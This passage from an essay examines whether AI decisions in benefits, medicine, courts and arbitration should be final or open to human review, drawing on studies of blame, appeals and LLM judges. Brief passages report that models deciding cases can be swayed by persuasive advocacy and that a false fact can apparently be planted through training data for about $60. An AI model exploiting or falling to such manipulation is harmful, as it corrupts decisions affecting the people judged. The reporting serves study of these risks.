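To protect her, a clinician would have to look at the X-rays of people who seem healthy, and the programme bought the software because it had no one to do that. If the programme required a human to read every image, it might screen far fewer people and miss more cases than the software does. It could instead send a radiologist the borderline images and a random sample of the clear ones. That would catch some missed cases and show how many there are, but the software's decision would still be final for most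 patients.

### Who answers for a mistake

According to a slide attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual, a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Many people find this obvious. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses the claimant and she loses her home. If a caseworker made the decision, the claimant can demand reasons and resent the caseworker for them, and the agency can discipline or dismiss the caseworker. If software made it, engineers can retrain the software or switch it off, but she is unlikely to regard that as punishment.

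When a system that learns from data does harm that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, it may be unfair to blame any of them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. Giving a human the final decision appears to close the gap, because somebody could always have said no.

Doctors already answer for decisions they make with AI. If a radiologist confirms a diagnosis suggested by an AI system, most legal experts consider the radiologist responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). The same article describes an emerging argument that doctors could also be negligent if they ignore a highly accurate tool. A doctor could then be sued for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted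 Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) expected to be liable as the "clinician of record" for any harm from AI advice, and compared making such decisions to "standing on sand".

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that arrangements like these often put responsibility in the wrong place. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human in a highly automated system can instead protect the technology and the company behind it. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. Her main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

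A 2018 death in Arizona has many of the same features. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on an employee in the driver's seat to intervene. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the employee, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, which people are known to do badly.

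Caseworkers can end up in the same position without any crash. In a speech published by the UK Judiciary (2024), the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, passed on another judge's warning that deployers can get round laws against automated decisions by having the machine make the calculation and "advise" a human what to decide, and that as machines improve, economic pressure will leave that human no time to question them. A caseworker who approves the refusal of the claimant's case under such pressure has the last word only formally, but the claimant's lawyer will still find the caseworker's name on the letter.

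Crumple zones are a reason not to give people responsibility without control, and a supporter of human authority can fully accept that objection. The remedy would be to give the caseworker time, information and real permission to disagree. This would cost far more than putting a name on a letter, so a rule that requires only human involvement is likely to produce crumple zones.

### Whom people blame

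Experiments suggest that people blame a human more when that human works with an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system. An audit then found a mistake by the team, ranging from misfiled applications to discrimination, but did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale.

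The human received 7 to 14 more points when the other member was an AI system rather than a colleague. After one serious error, an employee who worked with an AI system received about 65 points, compared with 51 for an employee who worked with another person. The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, which gave them an obvious motive to blame the machine. Participants saw the AI as less free to act, and in the experiment that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

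The cases were imaginary, and the team did not preregister the experiments. The human did not always get most of the blame. In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI system gave themselves 48 points, putting slightly more than half of the blame on the AI. The scenarios also described joint work, not a human who signs off an AI's recommendation.

A study of advice, which is closer to that arrangement, found a much smaller difference. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act generously. Participants assigned the adviser 37.5 of 100 points of responsibility if it was human and 35.0 if it was an AI system, and assigned the rest to the person who acted. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked about a human and an AI system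 involved in hacking bank accounts. When one told the other to make money and the other chose to hack, participants put more blame on the one that hacked, whether it was the human or the AI. Hacking is very different from work in a benefits office, but the result suggests that a caseworker who issues a refusal will get much of the blame for it.

Overseers feel less responsible when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Of the six actions shown on screen, an AI system left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for it than people in the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Those with one action could still have rejected it,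 but very few did. The one-action group also made better decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the AI had removed the dangerous actions. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether a system should require a human overseer if it performs best when the overseer has nothing to decide.

A person can face more blame for overriding an AI's recommendation than for approving it. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 1,202 Americans to imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit brought by a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. Versions of the case differed in whether the doctor had given a standard or an unusual dose, and in whether the hospital's AI system had recommended that dose.

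| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement added about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor chose. Its effects were less consistent among the 248 German doctors and 1,358 other Germans also surveyed. But when the AI's advice matched standard care, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject that advice than to accept it. Tacconelli and colleagues collected these data in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed since. If jurors do react like this, though, a cautious doctor has a reason unrelated to the patient to agree with the AI, and the human's final decision is less independent than it looks.

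### Holding the deployer liable

The law can make an organisation pay for a decision without requiring a human to make each one. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and it did not need to find an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer. The Australian government likewise had to refund the money it had collected under Robodebt, even though an automated programme had raised the debts.

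This approach has an advantage over blaming caseworkers, because the deployer chose the system and can afford to fix it. A legislature could go further and require an agency to justify a system in public before using it, with evidence that any promised human checks work. The agency would then have to defend its decision to rely on the system, which is the decision that affects everyone.

Compensation doesn't explain why a decision was made. A large company may treat it as a cost of doing business, and a government funds its settlements from taxpayers, including those it wronged. People who have suffered a serious injustice often want a particular person to explain it and face consequences, but that person doesn't have to be the one who handled the case. British financial regulation, for example, makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank's business and lets regulators penalise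 those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. A benefits agency could similarly name an executive who answers for its AI system.

The person who has the last word therefore need not be the one who answers for the decision. If the point is to sanction someone, an executive who can change the system is a better choice than a caseworker who can't. But if Susienka is right that someone must weigh what a refusal means for the particular claimant, an executive can't do that for thousands of people. The need for accountability supports human responsibility for AI systems in general, but the case for a human in every decision has to rest mainly on the arguments about judgement and respect.

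### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. They mostly had far more capable systems in mind. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted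 people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its report. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build.

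The distinction is useful for cars and drugs, but a benefits decision falls on both sides of it, because software can complete the whole task and the result is an act of government towards a citizen. The comparison with driving also leaves out that the claimant and the agency may disagree about the right result. Everyone in a car wants to arrive safely, so there is little left to argue about once the AI has the better accident record.

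## The case for letting the AI's decision stand

People who would let an AI's decision stand can accept that it will sometimes be wrong, because that is true of whoever makes the final decision. They ask whether a second decision is likely to be better than the first, and they expect this to be the case less often as AI systems improve. They object only to reopening individual cases, so they can still want a benefits agency to test its system thoroughly and scrap it if it does badly.

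### When a second look makes things worse

If the AI is more accurate than the agency's caseworkers, having them review its refusals using only the files it saw can increase the number of mistakes. When a caseworker and the AI disagree, the caseworker will more often be wrong, so letting the caseworker overrule the AI replaces more right decisions than wrong ones.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, accepts a version of this argument for predictions that organisations make in large numbers. He cites a study of domestic-violence arraignments, which estimated that following a machine's forecasts instead of judges' decisions could cut reoffending among released defendants from 20 to 10 percent. He also describes how community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and go back to human decisions, which had a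 far lower hit rate.

But an AI that is more accurate overall may not be more accurate in the cases people challenge. Suppose the agency refuses 2,000 claims, 40 of them wrongly, and 100 people ask for a review. Because people know their own incomes, those who were wrongly refused are more likely to ask, and they make up 30 of the 100. A reviewer who misjudges one case in ten corrects 27 of the 30 wrong refusals and wrongly reverses 7 of the 70 correct ones. The total number of mistakes falls from 40 to 20, even though the reviewer is wrong five times as often as the AI. Review reduces mistakes whenever the share of challenged decisions that are wrong is higher than the reviewer's own error rate.

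Huq warns in a later Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, that people may also appeal when the machine was right. Citing Paul Meehl, he adds that human review of even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. But Meehl's comparison of clinicians with formulas doesn't show what happens when someone with new evidence asks for a check.

The argument also depends on a measure of accuracy that everyone accepts. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, and that this changes the nature of the decision. If the agency wants to help people in need but has data only on their incomes, it may end up with a system that is extremely good at identifying who has a low income but not at identifying who is in need.

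### The same answer for the same case

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They had underwriters at an insurance company set prices for identical customers. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. If caseworkers vary like this, a claimant's rent depends partly on which caseworker handles her form. Software can remove most of that variation, and letting caseworkers reopen its decisions would bring some of it back.

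The book also explains why removing noise isn't enough. A common measure of error, the mean squared error, is the sum of two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors spread around that average. Suppose caseworkers overestimate incomes by $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $200. Their mean squared error is 50² + 200² = 42,500. An AI that overestimates everybody's income by exactly $150 has no noise and a mean squared error of 22,500, which is much better by this measure. But if the income limit is $2,000, the AI will refuse every claimant who earns between $1,850 and $2,000, however often they apply, while caseworkers would approve many of them.

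Errors shared across many decisions are easier to fix than scattered ones, because a single change can correct them all once somebody notices the pattern. Until then, though, they are hard to escape. If several lenders buy the same credit model, an applicant it misjudges can't avoid the error by trying another bank.

### Who gets a second chance

In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated 175,000 students' grades from coursework and past data. Students had no way to appeal the predictive part. In an essay in Psyche, Huq uses such cases to argue that individual appeals can make a system less equal. Families with more money and confidence are more likely to appeal. Some of their children will have deserved their low grades, but a sympathetic reviewer may raise them anyway. If the original estimates favoured wealthy schools, appeals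 leave those inflated grades in place and add more.

University places are limited, so if a reviewer wrongly raises one student's grade, another may lose a place. This argument against appeals is weaker for rent support, where one claimant's successful appeal usually takes nothing from other claimants. Abolishing appeals would also hurt poor students who would have appealed with a good case. An agency that worries about unequal access could instead help people appeal, or check a sample of refusals without waiting for appeals. And if unequal access justified abolishing appeals against AI decisions, it would count against appeals from human decisions too.

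### Settled results and outside pressure

Overturning an AI's decision about one person can harm others who have relied on it. A rejected job applicant, for example, might win a challenge after somebody else has moved house to take the job. Courts limit this kind of harm by setting deadlines for appeals and refusing to hear the same dispute twice.

This need for closure supports a time limit on appeals better than a ban on them. A landlord can wait a month to learn whether the refusal of the claimant's application will stand. Changed circumstances need different treatment from mistakes. If she had lost her second job a week after the refusal, the agency could leave its decision in place and let her apply again. But she couldn't use a new application to remove a fraud finding that affects her for years, even if later evidence cleared her.

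Finality might also protect decisions from favouritism. A caseworker can take a bribe, help a cousin or give in to a manager who wants fewer approvals. An AI system that uses only income records can't favour claimants for being polite or related to an official. But the pressure can shift to the people who configure it. A minister who wants more claims refused may need only one engineer to change a setting, whereas instructing a thousand caseworkers risks one of them telling a journalist.

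Language models can also be influenced in other ways. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that decide US, English and Irish cases after reading arguments written by another model. If better advocacy changes a model's ruling, people who can afford better advocates have an advantage. At a panel hosted by Harvard Law School, a speaker described research by Google scientists in which as little as $60 could be enough to plant a false fact in a model through its training data.

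### Huq's alternative to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq argues against creating such a right. He limits the argument to large numbers of similar decisions for which good historical data exist, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail, so it doesn't cover most trials.

Huq tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision. The first is accuracy, and the second is the claimant's interest in taking part and giving reasons. On the second, he points out that criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers, and that many find the procedure as baffling as any algorithm. He also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. A claimant may have to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. People on benefits already face stigma, and some might find a machine easier to deal with.

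The third ground is that a machine's method may be defective in itself, because it generalises from other people. Huq replies that human decision-makers don't always have individual evidence either. The last ground is AI's wider effects, including the extra power it gives to governments and large companies. Huq shares this worry but thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct the imbalance by using such a right.

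His point about dignity is a good argument against hurried hearings, but it isn't a reason to deny claimants the right to ask for a human, since they can still choose the machine.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system making the decision should not rely on flawed training data, and it should meet the industry's usual standards and comply with due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a credit model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the borrowers it gives a 70 percent chance of default do default. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents the idea as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

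He also excluded decisions with an ethical component, which he thought machine learning could not make in the foreseeable future. That boundary is harder to apply to language models, which generate text about fairness as readily as about credit risk.

### Auditing the system instead of the case

Huq recommends securing his proposed right through mandatory audits or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits. The reviewer would examine how often the system is wrong and whether its errors fall mostly on vulnerable groups. The designers would have to justify their choices against the best technology available. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes that agencies justify using a system and submit that justification to democratic review before the system makes any decisions.

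At the benefits agency, auditors might draw a random sample of refusals and approvals and phone employers to work out each person's true income. They could then compare error rates between groups, and repeat the test whenever the agency updated the software. They would have to choose what equality means, because equalising one measure of false positives makes another unequal, as Huq notes.

Suppose auditors check 400 of the agency's 50,000 refusals and find 8 wrong. The best estimate is that about 1,000 people were wrongly refused money, but the auditors can name only 8. If all 8 errors come from out-of-date job records, the agency can search its files for similar cases, reopen them and pay the arrears. If the errors have nothing in common, most of the 1,000 will never be told that their refusal was wrong.

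Huq himself mentions a victim of such an error. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Good audit figures for the whole system would not have helped her. Audits are better than appeals at finding faults that affect thousands of people, but they can't replace appeals for someone whose file contains an isolated mistake.

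Auditors also need to be independent, because a deployer may profit from the system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013, and state law imposed large penalties for fraud. Fraud findings rose sharply, and the agency's revenue grew from $3 million to $69 million. According to Psyche, about 85 percent of the 40,195 claims the algorithm had flagged by 2015, or some 34,000, were not fraudulent. When staff worked with the system, about 44 percent of fraud findings were false. Huq calls this not much better than flipping a coin, but it is roughly half the error rate of the algorithm alone.

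An agency in that position has little reason to look for its mistakes, and a principle of leaving decisions alone suits it well. Businesses have likewise asked legislators to exempt them from having to hear appeals of high-volume decisions.

### When to defer to a better decider

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would. On his account, they must then let its decision replace their own judgement. A hiker who follows an expert guide across a glacier only when she agrees with him gets no benefit from his expertise.

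Raz's account gives a caseworker a reason to defer to a more accurate AI, even when its answer looks slightly wrong. But it still allows some decisions to be challenged. In his example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator should accept the ruling even if they think it's mistaken, because they went there to end the dispute. They may disregard it, however, if the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up.

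Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, all but one of them whole, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum, though it may be only slightly off. The letter that ended the claimant's second job shows a clear mistake in this sense.

Raz's account of authority fits machines less well in two respects. First, he held that authority varies with the person and the subject, so an AI that is more reliable than the caseworker about incomes in general may be less reliable than the claimant about her own. Second, he thought that an authority's directive has to express someone's view of what people ought to do. A thermometer is more reliable than a hand and gives people good reason to believe that it is cold, but it has no authority to make them wear a coat. If the AI is an instrument of this kind, the authority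 belongs to the agency that acts on its output. It is harder to say whether a language model's written ruling expresses a view.

### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes accepting an AI judge if its opinions persuade expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. The only other condition is that engineers can protect it against hacking. In hard cases there is no known correct answer to check a decision against, and lawyers already assess judges largely by how persuasive their opinions are.

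The result depends on who the evaluators are. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 wrote answers that could look professional to non-experts, but the judges who marked its work thought it would be "disqualified outright" in a real exam. When another language model marked the answers, its grades differed substantially from the judges'. Current models are much better, and Volokh would use expert evaluators. But as models become more persuasive, even experts may find it harder to tell a sound opinion from one that is merely well written.

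In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects the whole approach. He argues that even if a system predicted exactly what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection matters less to the benefits claimant than whether the prediction is right, but it carries more weight in an appeal court, because the court's reasons guide later cases.

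### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The defendant's character influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect. GPT-4o, like law students in the earlier experiment, was influenced by precedent but little by the defendant's character. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

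Thirty-one judges spread over four versions is a small sample, but later work supports the same conclusion. In an April 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

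Posner thinks experienced judges may be right to depart from strict rules, and he does not conclude that AI should replace them. He asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His view assumes the judges had good reasons for departing from the rules. A defendant whose likeable co-defendant got a better result might call the departure favouritism.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. Newer systems have since overtaken all three models. The models' decisions varied far less than the humans' did, which supports the argument from consistency. But the humans balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case, and the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice,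 and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules. A deployer could therefore use one line of instructions to settle, for every case, a question on which human judges differ.

The choice of model can have the same effect. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems. Each system advised someone who could make more money by breaking a contract, even after fully compensating the other side. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. All the systems correctly calculated when a breach would be profitable. Rizner works for a legal software company, and the systems gave advice instead of judgments, but legal philosophers have long disagreed in the same way about whether a contract is a moral promise or a choice between performing and paying.

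More accuracy can't resolve a disagreement like that. A deployer that picks one model and makes its decisions final has taken a side, and will judge everyone by the same view, which many of them reject. Legislators can settle some of these questions by writing clearer rules, and where they have, the case for letting a consistent system apply them is much stronger.

### AI arbitration

Arbitration is the closest existing test of final decisions by AI. Two parties agree to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute, and courts will usually enforce the arbitrator's decision without re-examining its reasoning. In early 2025 Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus.ai, which it said could fully replace human arbitrators. The company promised to decide disputes within 72 hours for $10,000, compared with an average of $100,000 for ordinary arbitration (LawNext, 2025).

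The company's founders and a colleague tested the system on 100 hypothetical cases and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025). These results show that the system could produce complete opinions with few citation problems, but not that it chose the right winner. A legal scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) questioned whether US courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

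The American Arbitration Association, a much larger provider, still has a human sign each award. Its AI Arbitrator began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties check the AI's summaries of their submissions. The AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it.

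The association says the tool makes cases 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper. It was advertising time savings by February 2026, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced an award by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

A Quebec case shows what can go wrong when an arbitrator relies on AI that the parties did not choose. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed a claim against a public health body. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the award cited three court cases, an academic article and an earlier award, none of which existed. A Quebec court set it aside in 2026, apparently the first time a state court had done this to an AI-drafted award. Barry Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to the maxim "he who decides must hear", under which parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision.

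According to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a California bill with a similar principle would forbid arbitrators to delegate their decisions to generative AI and make them fully responsible for their awards. That seems too strict for two construction companies that understand the risks and prefer a quick, cheap decision. But the American Arbitration Association expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, where people often accept arbitration as part of standard terms they haven't read. If those terms also included consent to an AI, a customer could unknowingly give up both a human arbitrator and most of the right to go to court.

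## What different groups say they want

Researchers use surveys and experiments to ask people whether they want a human or an AI to decide, because everyday choices often don't show what people prefer. A customer may give up a human arbitrator by accepting terms she hasn't read, and a benefits claimant rarely gets to say who will decide her case or hear her appeal. Some researchers ask who should make the initial decision, and others ask who should reconsider it. Someone can answer these questions differently without contradicting herself, since she may be happy for an AI to process her loan application but still want to speak to a person if it refuses her.

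### Choosing between kinds of appeal

Henrietta Lyons, Tim Miller and Eduardo Velloso, who reviewed the responses to Australia's proposal on contestability, later studied what kind of appeal people would choose. Two of their studies used a choice experiment, in which participants compare review processes with different features and pick the one they prefer. The benefits claimant might choose between a caseworker who rereads her file for free in six weeks and an AI that makes a new decision tomorrow for $20. Because the combination of features changes from one choice to the next, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to participants.

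The more recent experiment, published by Lyons, Miller and Velloso in 2025, concerned university admissions. It varied who carried out the review, how independent the review was, how people communicated with the reviewer, the style of the review and its cost. Participants consistently preferred a human reviewer, a fresh decision and a low cost, and their preferences differed little across the eight stakeholder perspectives.

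A fresh decision would matter a lot to the claimant because the reviewer would have to work out what she earns. A reviewer who only checked whether the agency followed its procedure might find that it looked up the right record and correctly compared $2,600 with the limit.

Perspective mattered less than one might expect, since the people who run a process usually care about different things from the people who go through it. But the choices were hypothetical. A university that had to pay staff to reconsider thousands of rejected applications might choose differently, and so might an admitted student who could lose her place to a successful appeal.

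In an earlier experiment, *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues varied the reviewer, the way the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest process. Their reasons included dignity and having someone fully understand their situation, but also having the best chance of a favourable result.

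That last reason complicates using the finding as evidence that human review is fairer. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) theorised that people want control over the process because it improves their chances, and prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants thought interaction with the reviewer was important because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

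These results fit the theory but don't prove it. People who like to be in control may prefer a human because they can ask questions and notice misunderstandings, even if they don't expect to charm anyone. Influence also isn't always improper. When the claimant sends the letter that ended her second job, she is trying to influence the reviewer, who should take the letter into account.

### What people would want if a system flagged them

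Interviews let people ask for things that a researcher didn't think to offer. Amsterdam designed an AI system to detect illegal holiday rentals faster. After somebody reported an address, the system would estimate the probability that the home was being let illegally. The pandemic delayed data collection, and the city had not put the system into use when researchers chose it as a case study.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that this system had flagged them. The participants wanted to talk to the officials in charge, and to outsiders such as legal advisers, to make sense of the decision. They also wanted help with contesting it, from both the city and other people in the same position, and to see who in the organisation was responsible for what.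 Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contestability depends on cooperation between civil servants, citizens and third parties, not just on individual appeals.

Much of this has little to do with who makes the final decision. A host who wants an official to explain the result and hear a response might accept an AI's decision after that conversation. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar implication, in which citizens did not object to fully autonomous systems but wanted an exchange with the people who controlled them.

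Twenty-one interviews can show what kinds of help people want but not how many people want each kind. People with a home to rent out are also probably better placed to fight a decision than people who can't pay their own rent. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research with people who had applied for public services in the United States and India. Some of the barriers they faced, such as fear of contesting a decision and lack of access to legal knowledge, would not show up in a choice experiment. The article also disputes the assumption that human review is enough to make a process accountable. Applicants who have already struggled with human officials have less reason to be reassured by the promise of human review.

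### Whether adding a human makes a process seem fairer

Experiments from before 2025 mostly compared decisions made entirely by a human with decisions made entirely by software, and participants usually thought the human fairer. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found this even when the human and algorithmic assessments were identical. But few agencies that have bought an AI system are considering a return to fully human decisions. They are more likely to be deciding whether to have a person work alongside the system, and the evidence on that is much less clear.

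Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found only a few earlier studies of this question. Two compared full automation with a human supervisor, who in one case checked every decision and in the other only those the AI was unsure about. Neither found a significant difference in how fair people thought the process was. A third, by Nagtegaal, had the AI advise a human who then evaluated its output. This arrangement could make the procedure seem fairer for simple tasks. For complex tasks, people preferred it when they saw the alternatives side by side, but not when each participant saw just one arrangement.

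Yurrita and colleagues then ran their own preregistered experiment with 223 people, again on illegal holiday rentals. Each scenario described a city that used either a fully automated system or a human working with an AI. The scenarios also differed in whether the model followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, then rated the fairness of the whole process.

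Participants rated a human working with an AI as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that they rated the human higher on integrity too. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own. People who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also thought the process was fairer, and these ratings seemed to explain the effect of adding a human. Benevolence did not explain it in the same way. If that holds more generally, a caseworker who seems competent and honest would make a process seem fairer than one who seems sympathetic.

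In another exploratory analysis, participants who agreed with the city's rental policy tended to see more integrity in the decision-maker, and so more fairness. A city with an unpopular rule could therefore hire excellent reviewers and still get poor ratings for them.

An appeal process can also fail to improve people's view of a decision. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several ways for social media users to appeal against an automated moderation decision. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people feel more in control or see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. The appeals people wrote help to explain why. As well as the particular decision, they disputed the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, and restoring one post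 doesn't resolve those broader complaints.

This result seems hard to reconcile with the choice experiments, in which people cared a good deal about the design of an appeal. One likely reason is that the choice experiments showed the options side by side. A claimant offered either a person or an AI will notice the difference and may care about it, but a claimant who has known only one process has nothing to compare it with and will probably judge it by the outcome. Choice experiments are therefore better evidence of what people would pick than of how satisfied they would be once they had it.

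### When people choose the algorithm

Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a survey in which US law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch let about 4,000 people choose between a human and an algorithm. They randomly gave each person one of four scenarios: winning a coffee shop gift card, getting a bank loan, joining a trial of a promising treatment, or facing a fine in traffic court. They then assigned a human or an algorithm to decide, described the cost, speed and accuracy of each and the data each would use, and asked whether the person wanted to switch. Overall, 52.2 percent chose the algorithm.

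| Condition | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm cheaper or more generous | 61% |
| Same price or benefit | 43% |
| Algorithm faster | 57% |
| Same speed | 48% |
| No information about accuracy | 35% |
| Algorithm assigned first | 62% |
| Human assigned first | 42% |
| Bank loan | 58.4% |
| Gift card | 56.4% |
| Traffic fine | 44% |

The overall figure depends on how often the survey gave the algorithm an advantage. The algorithm probably had a better price in about half of the choices, since 52 percent is the average of 61 percent and 43 percent. With fewer discounts, a majority might have picked the human. About two-thirds picked the human when they knew nothing about accuracy.

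Even so, people were willing to make trade-offs based on accuracy and price. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74 percent chose the more accurate option. Only 26 percent chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy when the price was the same, but 42 percent did when the algorithm offered a better price. Using private data, such as credit reports, made no meaningful difference.

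Bambauer and Risch conclude that the higher the stakes, the more people want a human to decide. The traffic court result supports this, but the bank loan result fits less well, because people were about as willing to let an algorithm decide on a loan as on a coffee, even though the loan matters much more. Traffic court was also the only scenario in which an authority punished someone. People may feel differently about being punished than about being denied a benefit, which would matter for systems that look for fraud.

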